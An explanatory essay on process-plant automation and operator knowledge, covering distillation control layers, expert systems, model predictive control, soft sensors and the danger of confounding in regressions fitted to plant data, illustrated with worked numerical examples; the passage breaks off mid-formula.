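# Software and machine learning in place of operators' understanding of physical and chemical processes

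## What operators understand and what software is asked to replace

Refineries, chemical works, paper mills and drug factories make their products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating materials, often continuously. Engineers call them process plants, and a modern one runs largely by itself. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and software uses those measurements to adjust valves. The operator supervises the process, usually from a control room, and steps in when something goes wrong. Operators once knew from long practice how their process behaved. Much of that knowledge is now in software, as rules written by people, equations from physics and chemistry, or models fitted to past measurements, and the operator may see only the resulting instruction.

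Whether the operator still needs the knowledge depends on what the software actually does. A single common piece of equipment shows most of it.

### A distillation column and the layers that run it

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. It is a tall vessel with perforated trays stacked inside, and a pump feeds the mixture in partway up. A heater at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid, so vapour rises through the trays while liquid runs down over them. Where they meet on each tray, the component that boils more easily moves into the vapour, so the vapour gets purer towards the top. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column to improve the separation. More heat and reflux make the product purer but raise the energy bill, and too much vapour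 can hold up the descending liquid and flood the column.

The lowest layer of automation is regulatory control: the basic automatic loops that hold measured quantities at their setpoints. A setpoint is a target value, such as a temperature on one tray or a liquid level at the bottom. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on operating a plant with a reactor and a distillation section, uses the standard kind of loop, a proportional-integral controller. The control error is the setpoint minus the measured value, and in its textbook form the controller computes

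output = b + Kp × (error + error accumulated over time ÷ Ti)

where b is the output when there is no error, Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and Ti sets how quickly it works off an error that persists. The controllers in *OperAItor* also have a deadband, a small margin of error that produces no response. Nothing in the formula refers to boiling points.

The plant in *OperAItor* has eight such loops. Starting from normal steady operation, its designers changed the setpoints after five minutes and changed them back after 125 minutes. All eight loops settled without triggering a protective interlock or a top-priority alarm. The paper warns, however, that an operator can request a setpoint within its permitted range and still take the plant outside safe limits.

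Other software chooses the setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. Real-time optimisation calculates the most economical operating point. A model predictive controller then uses a model of the plant to compute how the plant would respond to different inputs and work out how to reach that point. The regulatory loops carry out the controller's instructions within seconds. If steam became more expensive, for example, a column's optimiser might calculate that a slightly less pure product was worthwhile. The predictive controller would lower heat and reflux together, in steps, and the loops would move the valves.

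All of this depends on the plant staying inside its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed or tested it. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that the upper layers keep the plant within its limits only while their model of the process remains valid. Outside the envelope, two automated responses remain. Alarms signal that a measurement has crossed a threshold, and the operator has to work out why and what to do. If that fails, a separate safety-instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, for instance by cutting off steam to the reboiler when the column pressure gets too high. Engineers call this a trip.

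Alhazmi's simulations show where one layer fails and the next takes over. They use the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model derived from a real chemical plant, on which researchers compare control methods. Regulatory loops alone kept the simulated plant within its limits in 24 of 39 runs. In the other 15, which covered five disturbances with three patterns of measurement noise each, the reactor pressure climbed to the trip limit. Alhazmi had set the severity of the disturbances to produce that result, so 15 in 39 is not an estimate of how often real plants trip. A controller with extra engineered logic, which among other things cut production as a limit came near, avoided a trip in all 39 runs, so the upsets were recoverable, but the basic loops had no means of recovering from them.

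### Running, predicting and explaining

When people say that an operator "understands the column," they may mean that the operator can run it, predict what it will do, or explain why it behaves as it does. A person or a program can have one of these abilities without the others.

The proportional-integral loop runs a process using only present and past error. Its formula includes no forecast and no account of causes. People can also run a process with little knowledge of why it works. James J. Davis, later US Secretary of Labor, learned as his father's helper to puddle iron, stirring molten metal in a furnace to purify it. Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book on computers at work, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, quotes his recollection that none of the men had studied the chemistry and that they "learned the trick by doing it". Someone who knew the chemistry only from books could have explained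 why stirring helps to burn the carbon out of the iron, but would very probably have ruined the batch.

Prediction is also possible without control or understanding. A formula fitted to several years of a column's records can forecast the purity of the top product an hour ahead. It doesn't move any valves, and its coefficients need not correspond to anything in physics.

In another part of Alhazmi's study, a scripted rule table, which matched fixed responses to alarm thresholds, kept the plant within limits in all 15 runs where the basic loops had failed. It identified the cause of the trouble in only two of them, whereas a large language model with the same information and permitted actions named the cause in all 15. The rule table's missed diagnoses made no difference on Alhazmi's measure of safety, but the runs do not show whether they would have mattered in a situation for which the table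 had no suitable rule.

### From the mill floor to the screen

Zuboff wrote the best-known account of operators losing one kind of knowledge and having to acquire another. She studied factories and offices as they adopted computers. Her sites included three paper mills, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review in The Christian Science Monitor.

Keefe writes in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health and safety that operators in older pulp mills sat at open panels beside the equipment, where they could see the effects of their actions. They manually opened the valves of the digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, and adjusted the chemicals by experience instead of sampling. Sometimes they added too much chlorine to the pulp, which exposed workers further down the line to bleaching agents.

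*What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, by Burton-Jones, summarises Zuboff's account of operators who had come to know their process by engaging with it physically, for example by feeling or smelling the pulp. Very little of what they knew was written down, and managers spoke of the "art" of running the plant. Zuboff calls this kind of knowledge action-centred skill, which people acquire by doing the work and can show only when the equipment is present. When computer control moved the operators to terminals, many felt that they could no longer see or touch their work. One worker Zuboff interviewed asked, "What does that number actually mean?" To answer that question, operators needed what she calls intellective skill, the ability to reason explicitly and step by step from data about a process they cannot see.

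The Christian Science Monitor's review of Zuboff's book mentions workers who depended on a machine they did not trust, and others who relied on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens. But some workers came to understand their plant better than before. Zuboff's explanation is that a computer system that automates a process also records it, and a person who learns to read the record can find things that nobody could have detected by smell. She coined the word "informating" for this and thought most managers neglected it. *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry* (Weikert, Persson and colleagues, 1993), a case study of a Swedish pulp mill, also lists the operators' mental picture of the process among the things that computerised control changes.

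*Memories of a Dying Industry* (Krebs, 2017), an oral history of Frogmore Mill in England, shows more clearly what operators learned through their senses. A paper machine built around 1895 ran there until 2009. The paper-makers felt the moving sheet for moisture and listened to the vacuum boxes that suck water out of it. They also watched the dry line, where the wet sheet stops looking glossy. If that line moved forward, either the sheet had become heavier or the fibres were holding more water. The two looked the same, but the paper-makers could tell them apart by the sound of the machine. Touch and hearing therefore helped them diagnose problems as well as run the machine. Yet they could not explain much of this skill. Jim Patterson, a paper-maker at the mill, once read a book through a night shift while he felt the reel for thin spots and corrected them, "without any conscious calculation".

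Patterson also told Krebs about a start-up crew who had trained only on a computer. One night their control screen showed a thin spot developing. Patterson said anyone with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognised a wire ridge, but this crew did not. They followed the manual, stayed in the control room and waited for the day shift, when an experienced paper-maker shut the machine down and changed the fabric.

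This story deserves some caution, because it is one craftsman's account of people he did not regard as proper paper-makers. Alongside it, Krebs tells the story of Patterson's colleague Steve Fuller, who helped start up a large newsprint machine in South Africa in 1985. The machine had all the latest controls, and Fuller experienced the instruments as an extension of his senses. But he had trained on old machines and had watched this one being built, so he knew where nearly every pump and motor stood.

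### The replacement argument

One response to such stories is to train operators better. Another is to improve the software until it no longer matters what the operators know. The reasoning behind the second response, here called the replacement argument, has three premises:

1. The software gives correct outputs in the conditions the plant will meet.
2. When it does not, someone or something detects this in time.
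3. Whoever or whatever detects it can bring the plant to a safe state.

Therefore the operator need not understand the process.

The argument allows software to be wrong occasionally, provided that something catches the error and the plant can recover. A person need not do this; the safety-instrumented system could, or a validator, a separate check that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it reaches the plant. The conclusion also applies only to operators, so the engineers who build and maintain the software may still understand a great deal. How strong the conclusion is depends on what "understand" means. The claim that an operator need not be able to explain the column is much more modest than the claim that nobody in the control room need be able to run it when the screens fail.

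Plant owners have reason to want the argument to be sound. The Frogmore paper-makers reckoned that training the senses took seven to ten years. Their trade had no formal apprenticeship, and juniors learned by shadowing their seniors. A mill cannot quickly replace people like that, and because they wrote so little down, it loses their knowledge when they leave. Software stays when workers leave, and it gives the night shift the same answer as the day shift. Zuboff observed in her book that visions of the unmanned factory promised an escape from the trouble of training and managing a competent work force. Some years earlier, in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, Zuboff (1981) had noted that managers often assume work goes better the less it depends on human intervention.

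Another, less self-interested reason is that nobody fully understands some processes. Studies of paper mills in the 1960s and 70s, which Krebs cites, found that operators often did not know the exact delay between an adjustment and its effect. For some catalysts and living cultures, no scientist can offer a complete mechanism. Requiring the operator to understand such a process would be demanding the impossible, yet the plant still makes its product. Davis and his fellow puddlers made good iron without knowing chemistry. If industry has long accepted operators who could not explain what they were doing, it may seem arbitrary to require an explanation from them once a computer runs the process.

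To refute the claim that the software's outputs are correct, a critic must find conditions that the plant will meet and in which the software is wrong, either often or with serious results. A clean test record does not settle the matter, because the claim also covers future conditions that the test may not have included. Candidates include the abnormal situations that Alhazmi lists: degraded equipment, faulty sensors and valves, operation away from the design point, and disturbances that the designers did not plan for.

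The claim about detection is wrong if an incorrect output can look right to every person and device that checks it until it is too late. The time available depends on how long the process takes to drift from its normal state to a limit. Zuboff gave a reason to expect wrong outputs to go unnoticed when she argued in a 1981 paper that it is hard to challenge information without knowing how it came about, especially for people with no independent experience to judge it against. She was writing mainly about banks and offices, so the point needs evidence from control rooms.

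To show that the plant cannot always be brought to a safe state, the critic must find cases in which somebody notices the error promptly but has no good response or cannot carry one out. A trip, or emergency shutdown, is supposed to be always available, but it has its own dangers because, as Alhazmi notes, process-safety incidents concentrate in startups and shutdowns. When recovery depends on the operator, the operator must still have the skill to carry it out. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that people keep such a skill when their job is to watch.

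## Knowledge written down as rules and equations

Software can make up for what operators no longer know only if someone puts that knowledge into it. The most direct way is to ask the people who have the knowledge and write down their answers. Engineers have done this with if-then rules and with equations that forecast how a plant will respond. Plants have used both kinds of software, but each kind leaves out part of what the people who wrote it knew.

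### Rules taken from experts

In the early 1980s chemical engineers took up expert systems, programs that imitate how a specialist solves problems in a narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base, a list of if-then rules, and an inference engine, a general program that finds the rules that apply to the facts at hand and combines them. In a conventional program, the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, which suits diagnosis badly because nobody knows which symptom will appear first. Keeping the rules separate also let engineers add one without rewriting the rest.

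Two invented rules for a distillation column show how this works:

- If the pressure difference between the bottom and the top is rising, and the liquid level at the bottom is falling, then the column is flooding.
- If the column is flooding, then reduce the heat to the reboiler.

An inference engine can reason forwards from the measurements. When both readings match the flooding rule, it adds "the column is flooding" to its list of facts, which triggers the rule about heat. It can also reason backwards, starting from a suspected fault, finding the rules that would establish it and checking their conditions one by one. Either way, the operator may see only the instruction to reduce the heat.

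Venkatasubramanian (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Engineering*, described a course at Columbia University in which chemical engineering students built such systems. One student, Karen Zilora, wrote a system to diagnose faults in an Exxon plant's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. She interviewed a process engineer and drew on Exxon's operations guide. Her system had about 105 rules and covered 27 faults, with their symptoms and cures. About 30 of the rules dealt with inference and explanation, leaving about 75 for the cracking unit itself, fewer than three per fault. Venkatasubramanian reported that the students' prototypes performed well within the limits of the knowledge they contained, but he gave no figures for how often they were right. He expected a full-scale system to take a year or more to build.

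Much of that time went into getting the rules from people. Usually a computer scientist, called a knowledge engineer, questioned a chemical engineer who knew the process. According to Venkatasubramanian, both engineers spent a great deal of time on this, the knowledge engineer learning the chemical engineering and the chemical engineer explaining it and learning some AI. He proposed teaching chemical engineers to write the rules themselves.

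That removes the interpreter, but it does not help with knowledge that people cannot put into words. The paper-makers at Frogmore Mill, for example, diagnosed faults partly by ear. Even if one of them had described a sound perfectly, the software could not have tested for it without a microphone and a way to recognise the sound. Zilora's rules came from an engineer and a manual, so they could include what an operator knew only if it had already reached one of them.

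Expert systems were also brittle: they could handle the cases their designers had in mind but failed abruptly outside them. Vaidyanathan's *Process fault detection and diagnosis using neural networks* lists brittleness, the difficulty of acquiring knowledge and the inability to learn among the drawbacks that kept plants from deploying these systems quickly. The flooding rule, for example, can fail when the plant raises production. More vapour goes up the column, so the pressure difference rises, and if the pump at the bottom runs slightly too fast, the level falls as well. Both of the rule's conditions now hold, so the system reports flooding in a healthy column. An experienced operator would probably remember that production had just gone up. Whoever wrote the rule can add that exception, but only after somebody has thought of it or the system has got it wrong.

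Venkatasubramanian later wrote a history of AI in chemical engineering, which Columbia University announced in *New Publication* (2019). In it he recalls that a credible industrial expert system took a lot of time and money to build, and that its rules were hard to update when the plant changed, for instance after a retrofit. The approach did not scale well, and in the 1990s interest moved to neural networks. Some expert systems did reach working plants. *Expert Systems in the Process Industries* reviews industrial applications, though its author, Stanley, worked for Gensym, a vendor.

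Another of the Columbia students, Steve Rich, tried to make his rules less dependent on one plant. His system used about 110 rules to reason from first principles about how the equipment behaves, so it could diagnose plants that had the same units in different arrangements. A list of symptoms and faults would probably have needed rewriting for each arrangement. Venkatasubramanian (2022), in *Teaching Artificial Intelligence to Chemical Engineers*, separates "know-how", the ability to follow a recipe, from "know-why", an understanding of the mechanism behind it, and compares them to refrigerator repair and thermodynamics. He was writing about students, but rule bases differ in the same way. Zilora's interviews and manual could supply symptoms and cures without the reasons behind them, and a system without those reasons has no basis for diagnosing new symptoms.

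### A controller that forecasts

Equations have had a much larger effect on how plants run, mainly through model predictive control, the layer of software just above the basic loops. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, trace one line of it to engineers at Shell Oil, who first applied their method in 1973. Two of them, Cutler and Ramaker, presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control. They reported that it handled changes in a furnace's inlet temperature better than a conventional controller.

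Dynamic matrix control starts from a simple model. Engineers raise one input, such as the heat, by one unit and hold it there while they record how an output, such as a temperature, changes until it settles. The recorded values are called step response coefficients. If s1 is the change after one interval, s2 the change after two, and so on, the forecast is

change in output = s1 × (move made one interval ago) + s2 × (move made two intervals ago) + …

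The formula assumes that doubling a move doubles its effect. It also assumes that effects add up, so when several inputs affect the same output, the controller adds their contributions.

Take an electric heater that warms water flowing through a pipe at 2 kg/s, with made-up response times. One extra kilowatt raises the outlet temperature by 0.06 K after one minute and by 0.12 K after two minutes, where it stays. The outlet is now 3 K too cold and will remain so if nobody does anything. The controller looks two minutes ahead, a period called the prediction horizon, and considers a single move of m kilowatts. It scores each possible move by a cost:

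cost = (3 − 0.06m)² + (3 − 0.12m)² + w × m²

The first two terms are squared forecast errors, so a large error adds far more to the total than a small one. The last term penalises the move, and the engineer chooses its weight, w. With w set to zero, the total is lowest for a move of 30 kW, which leaves the water 1.2 K too cold after one minute and 0.6 K too hot after two. With w at 0.018, the best move drops to 15 kW, which leaves the water 1.2 K too cold after two minutes.

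The controller must also stay within limits. If the heater has only 10 kW to spare, the controller chooses 10 kW, because the cost falls steadily up to that point. Industrial controllers treat some limits as hard, meaning no solution may cross them, and others as soft, meaning that crossing them adds to the cost. They also plan a sequence of moves for many inputs at once, over a much longer horizon, but carry out only the first move. At the next interval, typically about a minute later, they take new measurements and solve the whole problem again.

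The new measurements correct the model. In the example, the model forecasts that the water will be 2.4 K too cold one minute after the 10 kW move. If the thermometer then shows that the water is 2.6 K too cold, most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed would lower every later temperature forecast by 0.2 K. This assumes that whatever caused the error will stay constant. The correction works surprisingly often, and it doesn't require finding the cause, which could be colder water at the inlet, a dirty heating surface or a thermometer that reads low. If the thermometer reads low, however, the correction makes the water too hot while the screen shows it at its target.

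Qin and Badgwell's survey bears on the second premise of the replacement argument, that someone or something detects a wrong output in time. They found that most products recognised a sensor fault only when the reading went outside preset limits, and generally missed a sensor that was drifting within its normal range. When a measurement that the engineers had marked as critical failed completely, two of the leading products switched off at once, leaving the basic loops and the operator to run the unit. The survey describes products from around 1999, so later ones may do better, but it shows that a controller can forecast well and still be poor at detecting false measurements.

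### Where the equations come from

Most models used in model predictive control come from experiments on the plant rather than from physical equations. Engineers make 8 to 15 step changes to each input and monitor the outputs around the clock. A full test can last 5 to 15 days, during which operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation. The software then fits the model's coefficients to the recorded data.

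Qin and Badgwell explain that engineers fit models to test data because process units differ so much that deriving a model from physics and chemistry for each one is hard to justify economically. A fitted model mainly fills in between its test points, so engineers cannot expect it to predict accurately beyond them, whereas a model built on mass and energy balances holds over a much wider range. In practice, engineers combine the two approaches. They use plant data to estimate unknown quantities in physical models, and they sometimes overrule a fitted model when they know from physics that an effect must have a certain sign or size.

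The engineers also use their judgement to set the weights in the objective function. They have to decide how many degrees of error are worth one abrupt move of a valve, and which limit to relax when the plant cannot stay within them all. Qin and Badgwell report that turning such requirements into a consistent set of weights is difficult on large problems. Some vendors therefore let engineers rank their objectives in order of priority. If an engineer chose a weight because an earlier setting wore out a valve, the file would contain the weight but not the reason for it.

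Companies accept all this because it pays. When a controller holds a temperature steadier, the plant can set the target closer to a limit without crossing it, and the most profitable operating point is usually at the limits. Early users of a related French method reported gaining $150,000 a year on one refinery column by making more of its light product, and saving $220,000 a year in energy on two columns in a PVC plant. Running closer to a limit also leaves less room for error, so if the model is wrong, people may have less time to notice.

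In Qin and Badgwell's survey, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications by 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 per cent of those the survey could classify. These figures are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application, which could be a controller with a single variable or one for an entire chemical plant. Later slides from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, put the number at tens of thousands worldwide, mostly in oil and petrochemicals. The slides are undated, so their figure is a minimum rather than a current count. Badgwell and Qin's *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* also names refining and chemical plants as the places where the method is most widely accepted.

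This is the best evidence so far for the first premise of the replacement argument, that software gives correct outputs in the conditions the plant will meet. Companies are unlikely to have bought thousands of controllers that were usually wrong. But the controllers' success depends on engineers, who test the plant, choose the weights, and must update the model when the process changes. The engineers' knowledge reaches the control room in the form of the controllers' adjustments.

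### What a number leaves out

In the heater example, the instruction to add 10 kW came from a plant test, a choice of weight and an optimisation, but the operator sees only "10 kW". The philosopher Davis Baird has studied how a device can contain knowledge that its user lacks. In *Thing Knowledge* (2004), he argues that scientific instruments are a form of knowledge, alongside theories. He begins with the first electric motor, which Michael Faraday built in 1821. A wire hung in a bath of mercury and circled a magnet when current flowed. Faraday sent ready-made copies to his colleagues, who needed no experimental skill to see the effect. They all accepted that the wire circled the magnet but disagreed about the explanation.

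In 1943 the Dow Chemical Company was making magnesium alloy for aircraft. With too little calcium the metal would not roll properly, and with too much it burned when welded. Chemical analysis took days, and reading the alloy's spectrum from photographic film took hours, so Dow often learned that a batch was bad only after pouring it. Baird (1998) describes in *Encapsulating Knowledge* how Jason Saunderson and his colleagues replaced the film with light-sensitive tubes and electronics that displayed the concentrations within minutes. They began work in January 1944 and had a working instrument by September. Within a month of being installed in the foundry, it was analysing 4,000 samples a month. Baird writes that the builders had "skilled" the instrument, and that this "de-skilled" its operators.

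Some of that skill was knowledge that people reading the display would never need. The tubes gave erratic results when the light shifted slightly, so the builders put a ground quartz plate in front of them to blur it. The best capacitors on the market were not good enough, so the builders developed new ones with a polystyrene insulator. Every correct reading depended on both, but nobody could have learned about either from the display.

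An output carries knowledge if it is right because of something its makers knew. It conveys that knowledge only if the person who receives it can learn from it what the makers knew, including the conditions under which the output is right. Baird does not draw the distinction in these words, but his spectrometer is a good example. Each reading carried a good deal of knowledge about spectroscopy but conveyed only a calcium content.

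Many philosophers would object that knowledge is a kind of belief and that a spectrometer has no beliefs. Baird replies that this view favours words over things, and he proposes judging instruments by whether they work reliably instead of whether they are true. This section does not depend on who is right about the word "knowledge". The argument for replacing operators' understanding with software in effect applies Baird's standard. That standard is appealing in the foundry's case because Dow needed the calcium figure before it poured the metal and did not need foundry workers who could read spectra. But Baird also describes instruments as adapted to a particular niche, and reliable performance with one alloy is little evidence of how an instrument will perform with another.

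A calculation of heating power makes the difficulty plain. The power needed to warm a flowing liquid is

power = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

where the heat capacity is the energy that warms one kilogram of the liquid by one kelvin. For water it is about 4.18 kJ/(kg K). To heat 2 kg/s of water by 30 K, the software multiplies 2 by 4.18 by 30 and gets 251 kW. The operator sees only "251 kW".

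Now suppose the plant switches to an oil with a heat capacity of 2.1 kJ/(kg K), and nobody updates the software. The flow is still 2 kg/s and the instruction is still 251 kW. Dividing 251 by 2 × 2.1 gives about 60, so the oil heats up by about 60 K instead of 30 K. If it enters at 20 °C, it leaves at about 80 °C instead of 50 °C. The instruction was correct only for water, but an operator cannot tell that from the figure of 251 kW. The figure is also the same as yesterday's, so the error is easy to miss.

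A thermometer at the outlet would show the excess temperature rise, and a control loop connected to it would cut the power even if nobody knew about heat capacities. This supports the replacement argument, and it is why plants rely so heavily on feedback. The protection lasts only as long as the thermometer works and the loop reacts before the extra heat does damage. The loop also doesn't identify the cause, because the same 251 kW would have produced the same 60 K rise if the liquid had still been water and the flow had dropped to 1 kg/s. A change of liquid calls for a new value in the software, whereas a drop in flow may call for a pump inspection.

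Even an operator who could see the whole equation could not choose between these explanations from it alone, because it relates four quantities but does not show which of them changed or why. Venkatasubramanian points out that diagnosis depends on knowing which causes lead to which effects, and that the equations in plant models do not make this explicit. Engineers can write causes down separately, as researchers did in an influence diagram for a formaldehyde plant, but then somebody has to work them out and keep them up to date, as with rules.

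### Rules and equations that people can correct

Explicit encoding has a great advantage over a bare instruction because engineers can inspect and correct it. An engineer who suspects the heating calculation can open it, find the value 4.18, ask which liquid it refers to and replace it with 2.1. The software then calculates that 126 kW is needed, and the oil heats up by 30 K. The correction takes one line, and a colleague can check it with a pocket calculator.

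Rules, too, can be disputed and changed one at a time. If two engineers disagree over whether a falling level really indicates flooding, they can revise that rule and leave the others alone. The Columbia students typically devoted about 20 of their systems' rules to help and explanation, and Venkatasubramanian reported that Rich's system could explain its conclusions at four levels of detail. Alhazmi's rule table, which an engineer could check line by line, matched a language model at keeping a simulated plant within its limits. Such advantages help to explain why Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?*, still argues that AI in engineering will need first principles and technical knowledge built into it, even though purely data-driven methods have immediate uses.

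The software gets harder to read as it grows. The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey, for a plant making olefins, had 283 inputs and 603 outputs, which makes about 170,000 possible input-output pairs. Many of these will have no connection, but each response typically takes 30 to 120 coefficients to describe, so nobody is going to read them all. An engineer who distrusts one of the controller's moves can still plot the response behind it and check, for example, whether more heat makes the stream hotter.

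## Learning from plant data without a mechanism

A data-driven model is fitted to past measurements without a stated mechanism, so engineers cannot check the reasoning behind it as they can for a rule or an equation that somebody wrote. Engineers supply records of some inputs and of the quantity they care about, and a program finds a formula that calculates the quantity from the inputs. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that building such models mostly does not depend on the theory of the field. The same program can fit a formula for the butane content of a refinery stream or the moisture content of paper. This helps greatly where nobody knows the mechanism, but the program will also accept a formula that contradicts physics.

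### Building a soft sensor

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, usually composition, from quantities that are easier to measure. An analyser on the pipe is expensive to buy and maintain, and a laboratory result may take hours, whereas thermometers and flow meters give continuous readings. The soft sensor uses such readings to estimate composition between laboratory results.

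Researchers often test their methods on records from a debutanizer, a refinery distillation column that removes butane from heavier liquids. The liquid that leaves the bottom should contain as little butane as possible. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) uses 2,194 samples from such a column. The seven available measurements are the temperature and pressure at the top, the reflux flow, the flow of top product, a temperature partway up the column and two temperatures near the bottom. The example below uses this column to show how engineers build a soft sensor, but its times and coefficients are invented.

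Engineers begin by choosing the inputs. Too many can lead to overfitting, in which the formula reproduces chance patterns in the records that will not recur. The danger is greatest when a single measurement is a whole curve, such as a spectrum. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) keeps only a few informative regions of the curve and tests combinations of them on data not used for fitting.

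Next, the engineers align the inputs with the laboratory samples. If a technician draws a sample at 8:00 and the laboratory enters the result at 11:00, they pair the result with the 8:00 readings. Some inputs may need an earlier reading, perhaps from 7:40, because a temperature change halfway up the column takes time to affect the liquid at the bottom. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) allows for such delays by expanding the debutanizer's variables into 13.

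The simplest formula to fit is a linear regression:

estimate = b0 + b1 × top temperature + b2 × top pressure + …

The program picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between its estimates and the laboratory results. The two bottom thermometers rise and fall together, so the data hardly show how to divide the effect between them. Coefficients of −0.25 and −0.25 fit almost as well as +9.5 and −10, because both pairs add up to −0.5. But if the second thermometer starts to read 0.1 °C too high, the butane estimate changes by 0.025 percentage points with a coefficient of −0.25 and by a whole percentage point with −10.

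Partial least squares avoids such coefficients. It combines the inputs into a few weighted sums, chosen because they vary strongly with the laboratory results, and fits the formula to those sums. For the two thermometers, the weighted sum is close to an average. A neural network can also fit curved relationships, such as extra heat having less and less effect. It passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The program adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. The drawback is that there are many more weights to fit from the same 2,194 samples.

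Engineers should then test the model on records from a later period than the ones used to fit it. Picking test samples at random from the whole year would overstate the model's accuracy. The plant's state at 8:10 is nearly the same as at 8:00, so a model could score well by repeating values from training records taken minutes before or after each test sample.

Once the soft sensor is running, its estimates can be checked against each laboratory result. Suppose it estimated 0.40 per cent butane for the 8:00 sample and the laboratory reports 0.50. The software might add only half of the difference to later estimates, because laboratories make errors too. Engineers call this bias correction, and it resembles the adjustment that predictive controllers make to their forecasts. If the errors keep coming back, engineers retrain the model on newer records.

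### Soft sensors at a working refinery

In *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021) designed soft sensors for distillation products in two units at the Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia, one that cracks heavy oil and one that treats it with hydrogen. They compared several methods for removing faulty data and for fitting the model. They regarded choosing the model's structure as the main difficulty, a problem similar to overfitting. Their best designs improved on the soft sensors already in use by up to 19 per cent.

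The older sensors are a demanding comparison, since the refinery already relied on them. But the 19 per cent reduction in error is the best case, and it is relative. If a sensor's typical error had been 1.0 percentage point, it would fall to 0.81 points. Whether that is good enough depends on how close to the product specification the refinery wants to run.

A column may respond differently under different conditions, which limits how well one linear formula can describe it. In later work on the hydrogen unit, *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) used several linear models instead of one and reported substantial improvements over existing design methods. Engineers can still read each formula.

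Time-series foundation models avoid much of this work on individual plants. Developers train one large network on recordings from many sources, so that it can forecast a new series with little or no further fitting. *IND-Eval* (2026) is about how to evaluate these models on industrial data, and *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) is about whether they are worth their cost. Even if a model forecasts well, recordings from other plants cannot show why the operators of a particular plant opened a valve, and the reason can matter a great deal.

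### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

The tests described so far compare an estimate with what happened while people ran the plant as usual. A plant manager may also want to know what would happen if they ran it differently. *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), by George Box, a statistician who worked on industrial processes, is the classic source on confusing these two questions. It begins by restating the conditions under which fitted coefficients are correct on average. One is that whatever the formula leaves out acts as random noise that averages zero. An operator who adjusts an input in response to something the formula leaves out breaks that condition.

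Take a column in which s is the steam and w is an impurity in the feed, both measured as deviations from normal. The true purity of the product, in per cent, is

purity = 95 + 0.5s − 2w

Steam therefore raises purity and the impurity lowers it. No instrument measures the impurity, but the operators recognise a bad feed by the way the column behaves. They have always added three units of steam for each unit of impurity, so s = 3w. Replacing w with s/3 gives

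purity = 95 + 0.5s − 2s/3 = 95 − s/6

In the plant's records, an impurity one unit above normal goes with three extra units of steam and a purity of 94.5. An impurity two units above normal goes with six extra units of steam and a purity of 94. The formula 95 − s/6, where s is the extra steam, fits every record and will keep predicting perfectly as long as the operators keep to their habit. But it has the wrong sign, because it associates more steam with a less pure product. When a hidden cause, here the impurity, affects both the steam and the purity, statisticians call it confounding.

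Now suppose someone cuts the steam by three units to save energy, while the feed stays normal. The formula predicts that purity will rise by 0.5 to 95.5, but it falls by 1.5 to 93.5. An optimiser using this formula would choose the cut, because it appears to both save money and improve the product.

Feedback makes matters worse if the same formula serves as the soft sensor. The screen shows 95.5 while the true purity is 93.5. Some hours later the laboratory reports 93.5, and a full bias correction takes two points off the estimate. This corrects the level of the estimate but leaves its slope wrong. To raise purity by 1.5 points, back to 95, the controller follows the formula and cuts another nine units of steam, which lowers the true purity by a further 4.5 points, to 89.

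A real controller would probably reach a limit on steam before then, and an engineer who knows how a column works would immediately reject the minus sign. When nobody knows the mechanism of a process, engineers may have no expected sign to compare it with.

Box returned to the subject thirty years later in *Quality Quandaries* (Box, 1996), where he called records of this kind "happenstance data" and warned that a regression on them may predict well and still be totally misleading about causes. He also warned about errors that are not independent. If a bad feed lasts all day, the errors in that day's 1,440 one-minute readings will tend to be in the same direction. The readings may contain little more information than a handful of independent ones, but the standard calculation treats all 1,440 as independent and makes the coefficients look far too certain.

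Some recent methods try to select inputs that causally affect the variable being predicted. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* looks for them through delayed relationships between variables, with the aim of making the model more stable. No such method could correct the steam formula from the records of steam and purity alone, because a plant in which steam really did lower purity by one-sixth of a point per unit would produce exactly the same records.

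### Moving the plant on purpose

According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website at the University of St Andrews, Box said that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, you have to interfere with it instead of just watching.

In the steam example, the operators can go on responding to the feed while an engineer runs a test. Each morning the engineer tosses a coin, and the operators add one extra unit of steam for heads and take one away for tails. If d is this deliberate change, then s = 3w + d, and

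purity = 95 + 0.5(3w + d) − 2w = 95 − 0.5w + 0.5d

The coin toss doesn't depend on the feed, so over enough days the impurity will average about the same for heads as for tails. Purity will average one point higher on the heads days, when the steam is two units higher, so each unit of steam raises purity by 0.5 points, which is the true effect. A plant test can therefore find an effect when there is no theory to predict it, even if nobody measures the impurity or knows that it exists.

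Tests also help with variables that hardly move. Suppose purity rises by 0.5 points for each degree on a certain tray, but a good control loop holds that temperature almost constant. For a simple regression with independent errors, the uncertainty in the estimated effect is roughly

uncertainty = noise ÷ (spread of the input × √number of samples)

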